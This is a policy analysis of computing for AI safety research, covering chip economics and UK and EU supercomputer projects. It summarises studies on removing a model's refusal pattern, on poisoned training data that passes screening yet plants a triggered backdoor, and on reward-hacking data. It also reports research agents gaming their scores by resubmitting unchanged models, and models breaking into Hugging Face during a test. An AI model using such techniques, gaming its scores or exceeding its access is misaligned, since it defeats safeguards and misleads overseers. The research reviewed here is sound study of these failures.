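Researchers' demand is better evidence of whether a machine is obsolete, because demand should fall as the machine loses its value for research. The consultants London Economics counted 414 projects from 43 universities in their evaluation of the AI Research Resource, and Salmon reports that most users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. The consultants found that capacity was sufficient during the period they studied, but they saw signs that demand was starting to approach that limit.

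Relative speed matters to researchers racing to run the largest simulation or train the largest model. This was part of the National Audit Office's concern about ARCHER2. Relative speed matters much less to someone who wants to learn why an open-weight model gives false answers, since the model will behave the same way on the 15th-fastest computer as on the fastest.

### What an old chip can't do

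Memory is usually the first limit. A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips running it, and each parameter usually takes two bytes (16 bits). A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, or two A100s of the larger, 80 GB type, plus some room for the text it is working on. A model with one trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB, or 25 of these A100s. Retraining all of a model's parameters can take eight times as much memory as running it. In September, customers paid 39% more to rent an H200 than an H100, although it calculates no faster, which suggests how much they value memory.

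Researchers can get around the limit by storing each parameter in 4 bits. The trillion-parameter model then takes 500 GB and fits in one server of eight A100s. However, compression slightly changes how a model behaves, which is awkward for a safety researcher studying the original.

Once a model no longer fits in one server, the links between chips become the next limit. A100s in the same server can exchange up to 600 GB a second, but the network between servers typically carries around 25 GB a second per chip. When a model is spread over four servers, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In Nvidia's 2024 racks, 72 chips share links of 1,800 GB a second, so the same model would fit comfortably within one rack.

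An old chip still works, but it uses more electricity than a new one for the same calculations. A rack of the 2024 generation draws far more power than a rack of A100s, but it does about four times as many calculations per joule. Replacing eight A100s with one new chip of the same combined peak speed would save about 42,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or £8,500 at 20p per kilowatt-hour. Over five years that would roughly pay for the new chip at the £40,000 assumed in the renting example. By the same calculation, replacing H100s would save only about £2,750 a year, so the new chip would take more than 14 years to pay for itself. By late 2026 there was therefore a reasonable case for replacing a busy A100 to save electricity, but not an H100. The case is stronger at a site like Bristol's, where the old chips use power that a faster machine could use.

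Software support usually ends last. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA that no longer supports the V100, about eight years after that chip's launch. Owners can keep using the older version, but eventually a new model's code will need the newer one. A chip that few people use can have weaker support from the start. Dawn, for example, has the same Intel GPUs as Aurora, and far fewer AI researchers write programs for them than for Nvidia's.

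Plenty of research fits within these limits. On Delta, about 70% of the jobs on GPU servers used a single chip, and fewer than 3% used more than four. Large jobs account for a bigger share of machine time than of job count, so these figures understate researchers' needs, but small jobs are clearly common. Researchers can use an old chip to examine the internals of a small model, retrain one on chosen examples, or run hundreds of separate tests in parallel. They can also debug a program on it before using scarce time on the newest machine. Teaching needs even less computing power. Old chips are poor at training large models from scratch and at running the largest open-weight ones, and how much safety research depends on either is a separate question.

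### The measured values in the two formulas

The waiting rule's threshold is 1.44 times the doubling time. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years gives a threshold of 29 months, and its range gives 24 to 40 months. Any ordinary AI experiment is far shorter than that.

Splitting a purchase looks better when performance per dollar grows 49% a year than it did at 25%. Spending half the budget now and half after two years gives 7.4 units of computing over six years, against 6 for spending everything now. But the split gives 5.3 if performance per dollar grows as slowly as it did in 2023, and 6.2 if it grows 49% a year while server prices rise by 40%. The third view's main argument, that late buyers get more, therefore holds in some years but not others, and nobody has shown that they can predict which.

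The break-even formula uses the price per chip, which is about $31,000 for an eight-chip server at $250,000 and about $44,000 at the 2026 price. If running a chip costs $5,000 a year and a similar one rents for $2.74 an hour, the October price, owning is cheaper above the utilisation shown in the table.

| Useful life | Earlier price, steady rent | 2026 price, steady rent | 2026 price, rent falling 20% a year |
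|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 47% | 57% | 85% |
| 4 years | 53% | 66% | 90% |
| 3 years | 64% | 82% | 100% |

A centre as busy as Isambard-AI, at over 90% utilisation, should own its chips in almost every case. Renting is better only if the centre would buy at the 2026 price, rents then fall, and the chips last only three years. Rents could fall, given the surplus reported in November, but a three-year life looks pessimistic because the H100 was in heavy demand at four years old.

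Owning chips is harder to justify at a less busy centre. Delta's A100s averaged about 51% utilisation, which would justify owning them only at the earlier price and with a five-year life. But some of that idle time occurs during jobs, and someone renting the chips would pay for it too. The fourth view therefore suits occasional users and sudden peaks better than a national centre with a long queue.

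The evidence that old chips stay useful supports the second view, because a centre with enough power and floor space can keep its old machine running beside the new one. Atzori and colleagues recommend expanding the capacity to do this for conventional servers. For AI chips, the electricity calculation suggests a shorter overlap, with A100s retired sooner than H100s and small single-chip jobs moved to the older machine.

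## Whether safety research needs the largest machines

The limits of old chips matter to a safety laboratory only if it often trains large models or runs the largest open-weight ones, and the computing that safety experiments need varies enormously:

| Experiment | Parameters in the model | AI chips at once | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and editing a pattern in a model's internals | 4 billion | 1 | under 1 |
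| Retraining a small open-weight model | 2–8 billion | 1 | about 1 |
| 1,800 behavioural tests of a large open-weight model | 1 trillion | 8 | about 400 |
| Training a research model from scratch | 13 billion | hundreds | about 14,000 |
| Training a leading company's 2024 model from scratch | 405 billion | 16,384 | over 21 million |

### From one chip to thousands

Examining a model's internals takes little more computing than running it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that when a chat model refuses a harmful request, the refusal depends mostly on one pattern in the numbers the model computes. To find the pattern, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, averages the numbers for each group and subtracts one average from the other. If the researcher removes the pattern while the model runs, the model mostly stops refusing. In August 2026 AI agents combined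 this technique with retraining to make Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, harder to trick into harmful answers. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip.

The same work on a 70-billion-parameter model needs two or three chips, and disk space may run out before computing capacity does. Meta's models of that size have 80 layers and compute 8,192 numbers per layer for every token. At two bytes each, saving all of them takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens.

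Large batches of behavioural tests take more chips, but those chips often belong to someone other than the evaluator. Giving a trillion-parameter open-weight model METR's usual 1,800 runs, with the model writing 200,000 tokens in each, would take 50 hours on an eight-chip server that produces 2,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous runs. With a closed model, the tests run on the developer's chips and the developer decides how much testing to allow, so a public supercomputer would not raise the limit. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and that some get days with a model where they used to get weeks.

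Researchers have to train a model from scratch to study that first stage of training. In 2025, Souly and colleagues studied how many poisoned documents an attacker must add to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase triggers. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 2 × 10²² operations for the largest model. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 14,000 hours, at a cost of about $39,000 at October's rent.

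Leading companies work on a much larger scale. Meta's 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips used 21 million chip-hours, which would take all of Isambard-AI more than five months.

### Ten failures and one chip

The August experiment was part of a larger test of what AI agents can do as safety researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten measurable failures, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, they assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one H200, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They could see each other's results and continued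 for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that was honest in 60% of cases and is honest in 80% after retraining has closed half the gap to 100%. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, so agents could not score well by improving on only one benchmark.

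On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score.

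The computing cost very little. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take 75 chip-hours, or about $340 at September's rental price for an H200, plus the cost of scoring. Running the five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost up to $960. So the larger expense was probably access to the frontier model that ran the agents, which a laboratory can buy over the internet without owning any chips.

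### Poisoned data that needs clean data to work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, used similarly small models to find a fault in a common safety check. Developers screen training data for harmful examples and may test a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone. Clarke and colleagues found that a batch can pass this test and still plant a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

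In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model retrained on those lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the retrained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training steps did not explain the result, and with twenty times as many of the Michael lists and none of the ordinary model's lists, the rate was at most 4%.

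Clarke and colleagues suggest a reason. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the German. It attributes the habit to the task, which is the larger feature, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve the task. Clean lists have the task without the German, which leaves only the name to explain it. They express this in a simplified statistical model, where the share of the habit that passes to the new copy is

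L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to change what the model does with the task and with the name, respectively. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind gives 0.76. Those constants are illustrative, so the closeness to 72% is partly luck, but the formula has the right shape.

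The effect also appeared with a more worrying behaviour. They retrained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the way its work is marked. Each example included an instruction asking for that behaviour, which developers add so that the model will misbehave only when asked. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the instruction was present, up from 4.3% before training. When such examples made up only a fifth of the data, the rate was 15.7%.

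Both studies produced useful results with models that fit on one chip. Neither shows what would happen in a model a hundred times larger, and Clarke and colleagues note that they have not tested larger models.

### Whether the results carry over

The best evidence that results from small models hold for large ones comes from Souly and colleagues. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size they tried, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. People had generally assumed that the number needed would grow with the training data. If it had, results from small models would have made large ones look much easier to poison than they are.

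Chen and colleagues also repeated their best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held for all ten failures. But the original models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had at most about 33 billion, while the largest open-weight models have around a trillion.

The agents also worked on larger models. Twelve spent a week reducing all ten failures together in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve did the same in one of 72 billion. Claude Sonnet 5 then spent 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Its best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's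 normal procedure. The comparison favors the agent, which was working to improve its score on that audit, while the normal procedure has to cover far more than ten failures. Because the agents searched for fixes on the large models themselves, these runs don't test whether a fix found in a small model would work in a large one.

An earlier safety project by some of the same researchers didn't need the largest machines. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one could get 90% with perfect supervision, a method that brings the strong one to 75% has recovered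 half the gap, or 0.5.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two people scored 0.23 on the task in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. The models they trained had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the best method gave no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production equipment.

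This is a clear failure to carry over, but size may not be the cause. Sonnet 4 also had different training data and a different training system, and the methods had already transferred imperfectly to new mathematics and coding problems. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) has a similarly ambiguous example from outside safety. An agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and found that dropping mixup, a technique that blends training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. In a 22-million-parameter classifier, using mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. But the second classifier also had to sort images into 100 categories instead of 10, which probably explains the reversal better than its size.

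Results can also fail to carry over from large models to small ones. Earlier researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer questions about birds with names that went out of use in the nineteenth century, and it began to talk like someone from that period on other subjects too. Open-weight models showed the effect much more weakly. Clarke and colleagues got it in 72% of Qwen3-8B's answers to a user named Michael by training the model to give him the old bird names and other users modern ones. Someone who had tried only the original training method might have concluded that the effect needed a large model.

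The better argument for large models is that some failures can't occur in small ones. In July, Axios reported that during a safety test, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A 4-billion-parameter model isn't capable enough to do that, so researchers can't use one to study why it happened. Chen and colleagues accept a version of this point. Their half-hour method works for failures that already have benchmarks, but other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, or may be too slight in today's models for anyone to have written a test.

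### What open-weight models make possible

A researcher with an open-weight model can redo nearly everything a company does after the first stage of training. In *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents started with the unfinished version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which predicts text but has not learned to follow instructions. In 104 hours, for about $12,000 including chips and the agents' running costs, they turned it into an assistant that scored 48.2 on a set of unseen tests, against 47.9 for Alibaba's finished version. They used public data, much of it originally from stronger models, and rarely checked whether the answers in the data were correct. The main benefit for safety research is that a team can leave out one ingredient, repeat the process and see whether the finished model behaves differently, which it can't do with a model someone else has finished.

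In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an open-weight model six months behind would have about a third of the leader's time horizon, or between eight and nine hours compared with 27 hours for the best public model. The gap may also be widening, as one of the planners of a European "CERN for AI" now argues.

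A lag of some months matters less for research than for competition. When a new failure appears in a closed model, outside researchers can probably look for it in an open one within a year, provided the failure comes from general ability and not from something specific to one company's training. But to warn anyone before the closed model comes out, they need access to the model itself, and sometimes a lot of the developer's computing power.

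### What researchers say they lack

Allen and Taufer, writing in November 2026, still rely on a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers' access to chips. They report that a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time. If these were the larger kind of A100, they would have 320 GB of memory in total. That is plenty for either of the 2026 studies and enough to run a 70-billion-parameter model, but not enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, even compressed.

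Many scientists are dissatisfied with their computing. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites a survey in which 66% of scientists rated theirs three out of five or lower, and only 10% had the newest hardware. It also reports that African researchers wait six days between attempts, compared with 30 minutes for researchers in G7 countries. In work such as the agents' search, 150 attempts made one after another would take 75 hours with the shorter wait and almost two and a half years with the longer one. A public machine can help these researchers a great deal without being large.

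Other evidence suggests that chips are not the main shortage. *Resource Democratization*, based on a survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the early 2020s, found more concern about talent and data than about computing. A report on the same survey from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that academics were more likely than industry researchers to say their computing needs were growing faster than their access. But most academics did not cite computing as a major limit. Models have become much larger since then, so the survey is a weak guide to 2026.

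Studies of published papers disagree about whether more computing brings more influence. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers using more computing tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title from papers at leading language processing conferences. A positive correlation would not prove much, because famous groups attract both chips and citations. Neither the two studies nor the surveys isolate safety research, so a planner can't use them alone to decide how large a machine safety work needs.

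Companies' safety teams may have far more computing power than a public laboratory. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical model of how a company should divide its chips, starts from an assumed split of 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. American frontier data centres hold the equivalent of about 4.1 million H100s, according to *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online map that uses Epoch AI's data. Five per cent of that is about 207,000 chips, or 38 times the number in Isambard-AI. If companies devote anything like this many chips to safety, a public laboratory has little reason to duplicate work that they can do at the largest scale and are willing to publish.

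### The UK's estimate of demand

The British government paid the consultants Technopolis £162,290 for a "bottom-up" study of demand for AI computing, according to Contracts Finder (2025). A bottom-up estimate starts from what individual users say they need and scales it up to the whole country. Salmon reports that the study estimated current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031.

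The present-day figure is hard to believe. It equals 3.8 to 4.6 million chips running continuously, about as many as in all the American frontier data centres just mentioned. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use 23 to 28 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, while the Office for National Statistics gives an estimate of 4.5 terawatt-hours for all the UK's data centres. They would need at least 2.6 gigawatts of power, but the chair of a UK parliamentary committee hearing put the country's total data centre capacity at around 1.6 gigawatts. British users rent computers abroad, and demand can exceed supply, but neither seems likely to explain so large a gap.

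Another number from the study suggests that the error may be a factor of 100. Salmon reports that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand. The public AI machines could supply at most 49 million H100-hours a year, based on the online map's figure for their speed. If that is 15% of demand, the total is about 330 million hours, a hundredth of the lower reported figure. This may be a coincidence, since the 15% could refer to users instead of hours or include other machines. But a total of 330 to 400 million hours, or roughly 38,000 to 46,000 chips running all year, would be plausible for a country of the UK's size, and planners should not use the reported billions of hours until Technopolis explains them.

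The sample is also a problem, because the trade association techUK's *Call for input* invited anyone who used or expected to use high-performance computing for AI, so people with a particular interest were the most likely to answer. Technopolis notes that users of the national facilities are probably overrepresented. These respondents may need more computing than the average researcher, and if so, scaling up their answers would exaggerate demand. The questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, covers AI users in general, so even an accurate total would include companies and every branch of science. Safety researchers might account for a few per cent of it, or much less.

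### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test whether safety results depend on size by repeating the same experiment on models that differ in little else, which would require a single family of models from one developer. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-3-4b, a Google model with half as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, while Qwen3-8B barely learned it from 100,000. Anyone who compared only those two models might attribute the difference to size when it came from the developers' training methods.

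Suppose a developer offered five models with 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 billion parameters. A team could take Chen and colleagues' best method for each of the ten failures and run it three times at each size to measure chance variation. If the smallest model takes half a chip-hour and chip time rises in proportion to the parameters, one run at all five sizes takes about 170 chip-hours and the full set about 5,100. Isambard-AI provides that much in an hour. Scoring the models and moving data between chips might multiply the total several times, but the work would still take less than a day on the whole machine. The largest model would need perhaps 100 closely linked chips if the team retrained all its parameters, and far fewer if it used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

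If the fixes work equally well at every size, a centre can do most of its research on small models and check a sample of the results on larger ones. If they weaken steadily as models grow, researchers can estimate how much weaker they will be in still larger models, though less confidently the further they extrapolate. A fix that works up to 128 billion parameters and then fails would be the strongest argument for a large public machine. A company would have to run the last step on its own frontier model and publish the result even if the fix failed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.

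The answer would also affect when to spend. In the theoretical model of company computing, safety knowledge reduces every later risk, which favours paying for research early. But early research has to use weaker AI models, so the money is well spent only if the findings still hold for later, stronger ones.

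## Whether public bodies can build quickly enough

Funding safety research early helps only if the money produces a working computer while the research questions still matter. The UK is a good test of how long that takes, because in March 2023 one expert panel, the Future of Compute Review, recommended that the government provide both a computing resource for AI researchers and an "exascale" supercomputer, which does a billion billion calculations a second. The panel wanted ministers to start building the supercomputer immediately and have it running by 2026.

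| | AI Research Resource | Next National Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Government's decision | Funded in late 2023 | Announced in late 2023, cancelled in 2024, funded in 2025 |
| Open to users | Summer 2025 | Early 2028 (expected) |
| Cost | £250 million for two machines | Up to £750 million, including five years of running costs |

The gap between the two is less than a year when measured from the decision that released the money. Most of the overall difference comes from the time the government took to decide.

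### Two AI machines in under two years

Supercomputers of Isambard-AI's size usually take three to five years from funding to opening, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Isambard-AI took under two years, including less than 18 months of building. The government confirmed the money in late 2023. In early 2024 the team finalised the design and installed a small first machine, and builders started on the main site that summer. Researchers were running pilot projects on the small machine by the end of the year. The main machine was installed in early 2025, and ordinary users started using it in August.

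The team saved time by overlapping steps that public projects often take one after another. Staff could learn to run the system on 168 chips while the site for the other 5,000 was still under construction. The team also avoided two of the slowest jobs by using prefabricated housing and a site that already had electricity.

Dawn, in Cambridge, reached the public no faster, although it has about a fifth as many chips. According to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dawn offered early access on about 400 of its Intel chips in July 2024. The full 1,024 were not in public service until July 2025, when the AI Research Resource formally opened. Installing chips is evidently only part of the job, since somebody also has to test them, write the application rules and support users.

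Expansion has been slower than the first build. In April 2026 both machines had the same number of chips as at launch, although the government had announced £36 million to raise capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026 (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The minister's answer covered only these two machines, so it might have left out a new one beside Dawn.

The government's larger promise is to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030 for a little over £1 billion. At the first phase's prices, that money would add four times the existing capacity, for a total of five times. To reach twenty times, the government would need to get 4.75 times as much computing per pound as in 2024. At the average improvement of 49% a year that Epoch AI reports, that would take nearly four years, so the plan works only if the government buys most of the chips in 2028 or later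 and prices don't rise meanwhile. In effect, the government has adopted the third view, along with its risk of guessing future prices wrongly.

### What the evaluation found

The government paid the consultants London Economics £265,224 to evaluate the programme. According to the contract notice, BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, the evaluation was meant to assess whether the programme had improved access to computing and led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. It was also meant to cover what had gone well and badly in delivery.

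The resulting baseline evaluation, published in November 2026, covers the set-up and first period of operation. Salmon reports that London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with the 414 projects mentioned earlier. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to innovations, products or services, and the consultants also found that the people running the machines had gained skills. A companion report put the return on the UK's wider spending on AI computing at £6 for every £1. That figure must depend heavily on forecasts, because the machines had been open for little more than a year.

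Capacity was sufficient at first. The strain that the consultants predicted came from Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that invests in start-ups and gives them dedicated time on Isambard-AI. By setting it up, ministers added a new group of users to a fixed number of chips. If university researchers face longer queues in 2027, that decision may be more responsible than any growth in academic demand.

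The user survey supports the claim that people who got time on the machines were glad to have it, but it can't show what they would have done otherwise. Some might have rented chips, used a university cluster or run a smaller version of the same experiment. A survey of users is also likely to miss people who were rejected or gave up on the form, though they know most about whether the application process works. Researchers deciding whether their project produced an "innovation" have some reason to say yes, since their next application will go to the same programme.

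A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should have had similarly good ideas, so a difference in what they published two years later would mostly reflect the access to computing. The programme awards time through competitive calls, so an evaluator could do this cheaply if the programme keeps the scores and the names of unsuccessful applicants. The same comparison would work for safety projects, whose effect on AI safety is almost impossible to measure by asking people.

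### The Edinburgh machine

ARCHER2, the general-purpose national supercomputer, was due in May 2020 but did not open until November 2021, because its advanced hardware and new software needed far more testing than expected. According to the National Audit Office, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that distributes most public research money, already believed by then that only an exascale machine could answer some scientific questions. UKRI and its parent department commissioned a business case for one but did not approve it.

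Reviews in 2021 and 2023 repeated the advice. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 cancelled the project within weeks, and the two parties have since argued about whether the money ever existed. The auditors attributed the cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges". Sir Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that UKRI had seen the need in time and written the case, but the government lacked the money. In June 2025 ministers revived the project with up to £750 million.

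The machine should cost about ten times as much as ARCHER2 to build and maintain, and could use up to eight times as much electricity. The auditors expected engineers to switch it on in December 2027, and EPCC, which will run it, expects it to be operating in early 2028.

Delay has also changed what the money buys. The budget is fixed, so the machine's speed will depend on prices when UKRI signs the contract. Chapman told MPs in June 2026 that the machine would be in the world's top 50, but that he could not give its ranking until the contract was signed. Because of the delay, UKRI is buying during the steepest rise in server prices for years. If the government had signed in 2024, it would have got older chips but avoided those prices.

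The plan was to close ARCHER2 in November 2026, 13 months before its successor starts up and somewhat longer before researchers can use it. Chapman said there should be no gap for users, because UKRI has paid for several smaller machines that together offer more capacity than ARCHER2. One of them, Mary Coombs in Cheshire, runs at 24.4 petaflops, compared with ARCHER2's 19.5.

That probably overstates how smooth the change will be. ARCHER2 uses conventional processors, and a researcher can't tell from a total in petaflops whether an existing program will run well on another kind of machine. Some teams will have to move their programs in late 2026 and again in 2028. ARCHER2's managers had also been giving priority to jobs that no other British machine could run, and those are the hardest to spread over several smaller machines. Still, the smaller machines make the gap much less damaging than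 a simple closure would be.

### Optimistic cases and money that cannot move

The National Audit Office found three habits that slow or spoil British research projects. Its clearest examples come from an aircraft and a plant science laboratory, so they only partly explain the Edinburgh delay.

The aircraft was a flying laboratory for atmospheric research, first flown in 1981. In 2021 UKRI approved £49 million to keep it going until 2040. The business case described the upgrade as "very low risk", although nobody had done detailed feasibility studies. Designing a new fuel system was much harder than expected, and one key instrument became far more expensive to install. The project spent £9.5 million on instruments it then decided not to fit. In February 2026, after £46 million had been spent, UKRI stopped funding the aircraft. Chapman told MPs that drones and ground instruments had improved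 since 2021 and that about 80% of the new equipment could be reused. Obsolescence played a part, but the upgrade was already late and incomplete before anyone gave that as a reason for stopping.

The auditors trace this optimism to the way projects compete for money. The research council that writes the estimate wants its project funded, and a cautious estimate makes that less likely. This competition is also why few sponsors propose to build in phases, since they can't be sure of getting money for the second phase.

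UKRI also fixed budgets too early. In 2020 it set maximum budgets for the aircraft and for an upgrade of the John Innes Centre, the plant laboratory, one or two years before it approved the business cases and well before the designs were ready. When building costs rose, the laboratory's managers cut the design. The laboratory will now get £368 million instead of £318 million, for a building that can support less research than the one UKRI approved.

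A fund with 30 projects should be able to move money from late projects to ones that are ready to spend. UKRI suspended such transfers from November 2023 to July 2025 because it feared overspending its total budget. Its infrastructure projects spent £81 million less than planned over two years, and UKRI did not add the money to the fund in later years. The delayed projects will still get their full budgets, so less is left for new ones. In December 2025 UKRI dropped four projects it had already approved and announced.

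UKRI's leaders dispute some of this. Chapman told MPs that UKRI manages infrastructure as one portfolio and that it had come in on budget every year for five years. The auditors found no single portfolio. The budget claim is compatible with their findings, but staying on budget is weak evidence that the portfolio is well run, because a fund that can't move money forward is unlikely to overspend.

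Some rules have changed since. UKRI can now approve projects of up to £100 million without going to its department, and the main part of a business case should be 12 pages instead of the 400 that were common. The Treasury also lets the department carry 1.5% of its spending from one year to another. On UKRI's average budget of about £9.65 billion a year, 1.5% would be about £145 million, enough to have covered the whole £81 million.

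Chapman's remedy for optimism is to release money in stages. A project first gets a small sum to work out its full costs, and UKRI then decides whether to go on. This would have helped the aircraft and the laboratory. But he says the planning step can take two or three years, longer than Isambard-AI took from funding to opening. That is too slow for a supercomputer that lasts about five years, unless the centre plans before the money for the machine is available.

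### The quantum computing centre

The same auditors praise the National Quantum Computing Centre, which the government set up in 2020 to build prototype quantum computers and let developers try them. Nobody knew which technology would succeed, so the centre paid for seven prototypes that use five approaches. Its business case set firm goals for the first five years and only rough ones after that. UKRI and the department changed their approval process so that some building work could start early. When construction ran late, the centre rented laboratory space nearby. It also changed one laboratory's specification after an unexpected advance in one technology.

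In July 2025 the Treasury gave the centre at least £287 million over ten years. The government had set the centre up five years earlier, so this funding can't explain its early speed, which came from the phased plan and the freedom to change it. The ten-year budget should make it easier to keep staff and sign long contracts, but it is too soon to tell whether it does.

The government has given only a few such budgets. Emran Mian, the department's top civil servant, told the Public Accounts Committee that having many of them would leave too little money free when science changes. Chapman would rather have a little freedom to move money between years than a ten-year budget. He quoted a colleague abroad who called seven-year budgets both the best and the worst thing about science in their country. The government has taken a middle course for quantum computers by publishing performance criteria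 now and promising to buy, in the next spending period, a machine that meets them.

Even this centre was subject to ordinary public-sector rules. One research council froze hiring from September 2024 to September 2025, and the centre struggled to recruit and keep staff in a competitive field. A similar freeze would harm an evaluation facility more, because most of its value lies in its staff. At METR's latest doubling time, the models' time horizon would grow tenfold during a 12-month freeze.

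### A machine for several makers' chips

Mian also told MPs that the government had changed how it will buy the next AI supercomputer. In the past it would have bought the fastest chips, probably from one or two American companies. Now it wants a system that can use several kinds of chip, so that British chip designers can get their first large customer. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, the machine will cost £750 million, including £400 million for specialised chips, and should open in 2030 as part of the AI Research Resource. It is separate from the Edinburgh machine, which has the same budget.

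An open design makes a centre less dependent on Nvidia and leaves room for chips that don't exist yet, which is useful when the government is planning a machine four years ahead. But it requires more work on software and testing. Researchers already find Dawn's Intel chips harder to use than Nvidia's, and a chip from a company that has never had a large customer will probably have weaker software than Intel's. New hardware and software alone delayed ARCHER2 by 18 months. A similar delay would push the new machine into 2031 and make the twentyfold target hard to meet.

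The government could reduce the risk by opening the machine with chips that already work and adding the British ones as they pass tests. A start-up's delay would then hold up only its own part of the system, and researchers could use the rest. This approach would also show whether the purpose is research or industrial policy. If safety researchers avoid the new chips, the £400 million may still help British companies, but those chips shouldn't count towards the capacity available to researchers.

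### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European Union chose sites for its AI Factories quickly but has been slower to open the machines. The European Commission defines an AI Factory as a supercomputer suited to AI, together with a staff who help companies and researchers use it. One or more countries propose a site, and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking judges the proposals and signs an agreement with the host. It then holds a tender for the machine and pays up to half the cost.

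EuroHPC chose seven sites in December 2024, six in March 2025 and six more that October. The Commission planned to buy and install at least nine new AI supercomputers during 2025 and 2026. LUMI-AI, one of the first seven, will open to users in 2027, more than two years after its selection.

EuroHPC chose Jülich in Germany as the site for JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, in June 2022. It signed the contract for the computer in October 2023 and opened it in September 2025. Like Isambard-AI, JUPITER sits in prefabricated modules, and it took a similar time from contract to opening. The tender between several governments added the 16 months between the choice of site and the contract.

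Each gigafactory is to have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, some 18 times as many as Isambard-AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for four or five of them, much of it from private investors. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest. But EuroHPC had no legal power to fund gigafactories, and the member states changed its rules only in January 2026. The Commission had intended to open the formal competition by the end of 2025 and missed that date.

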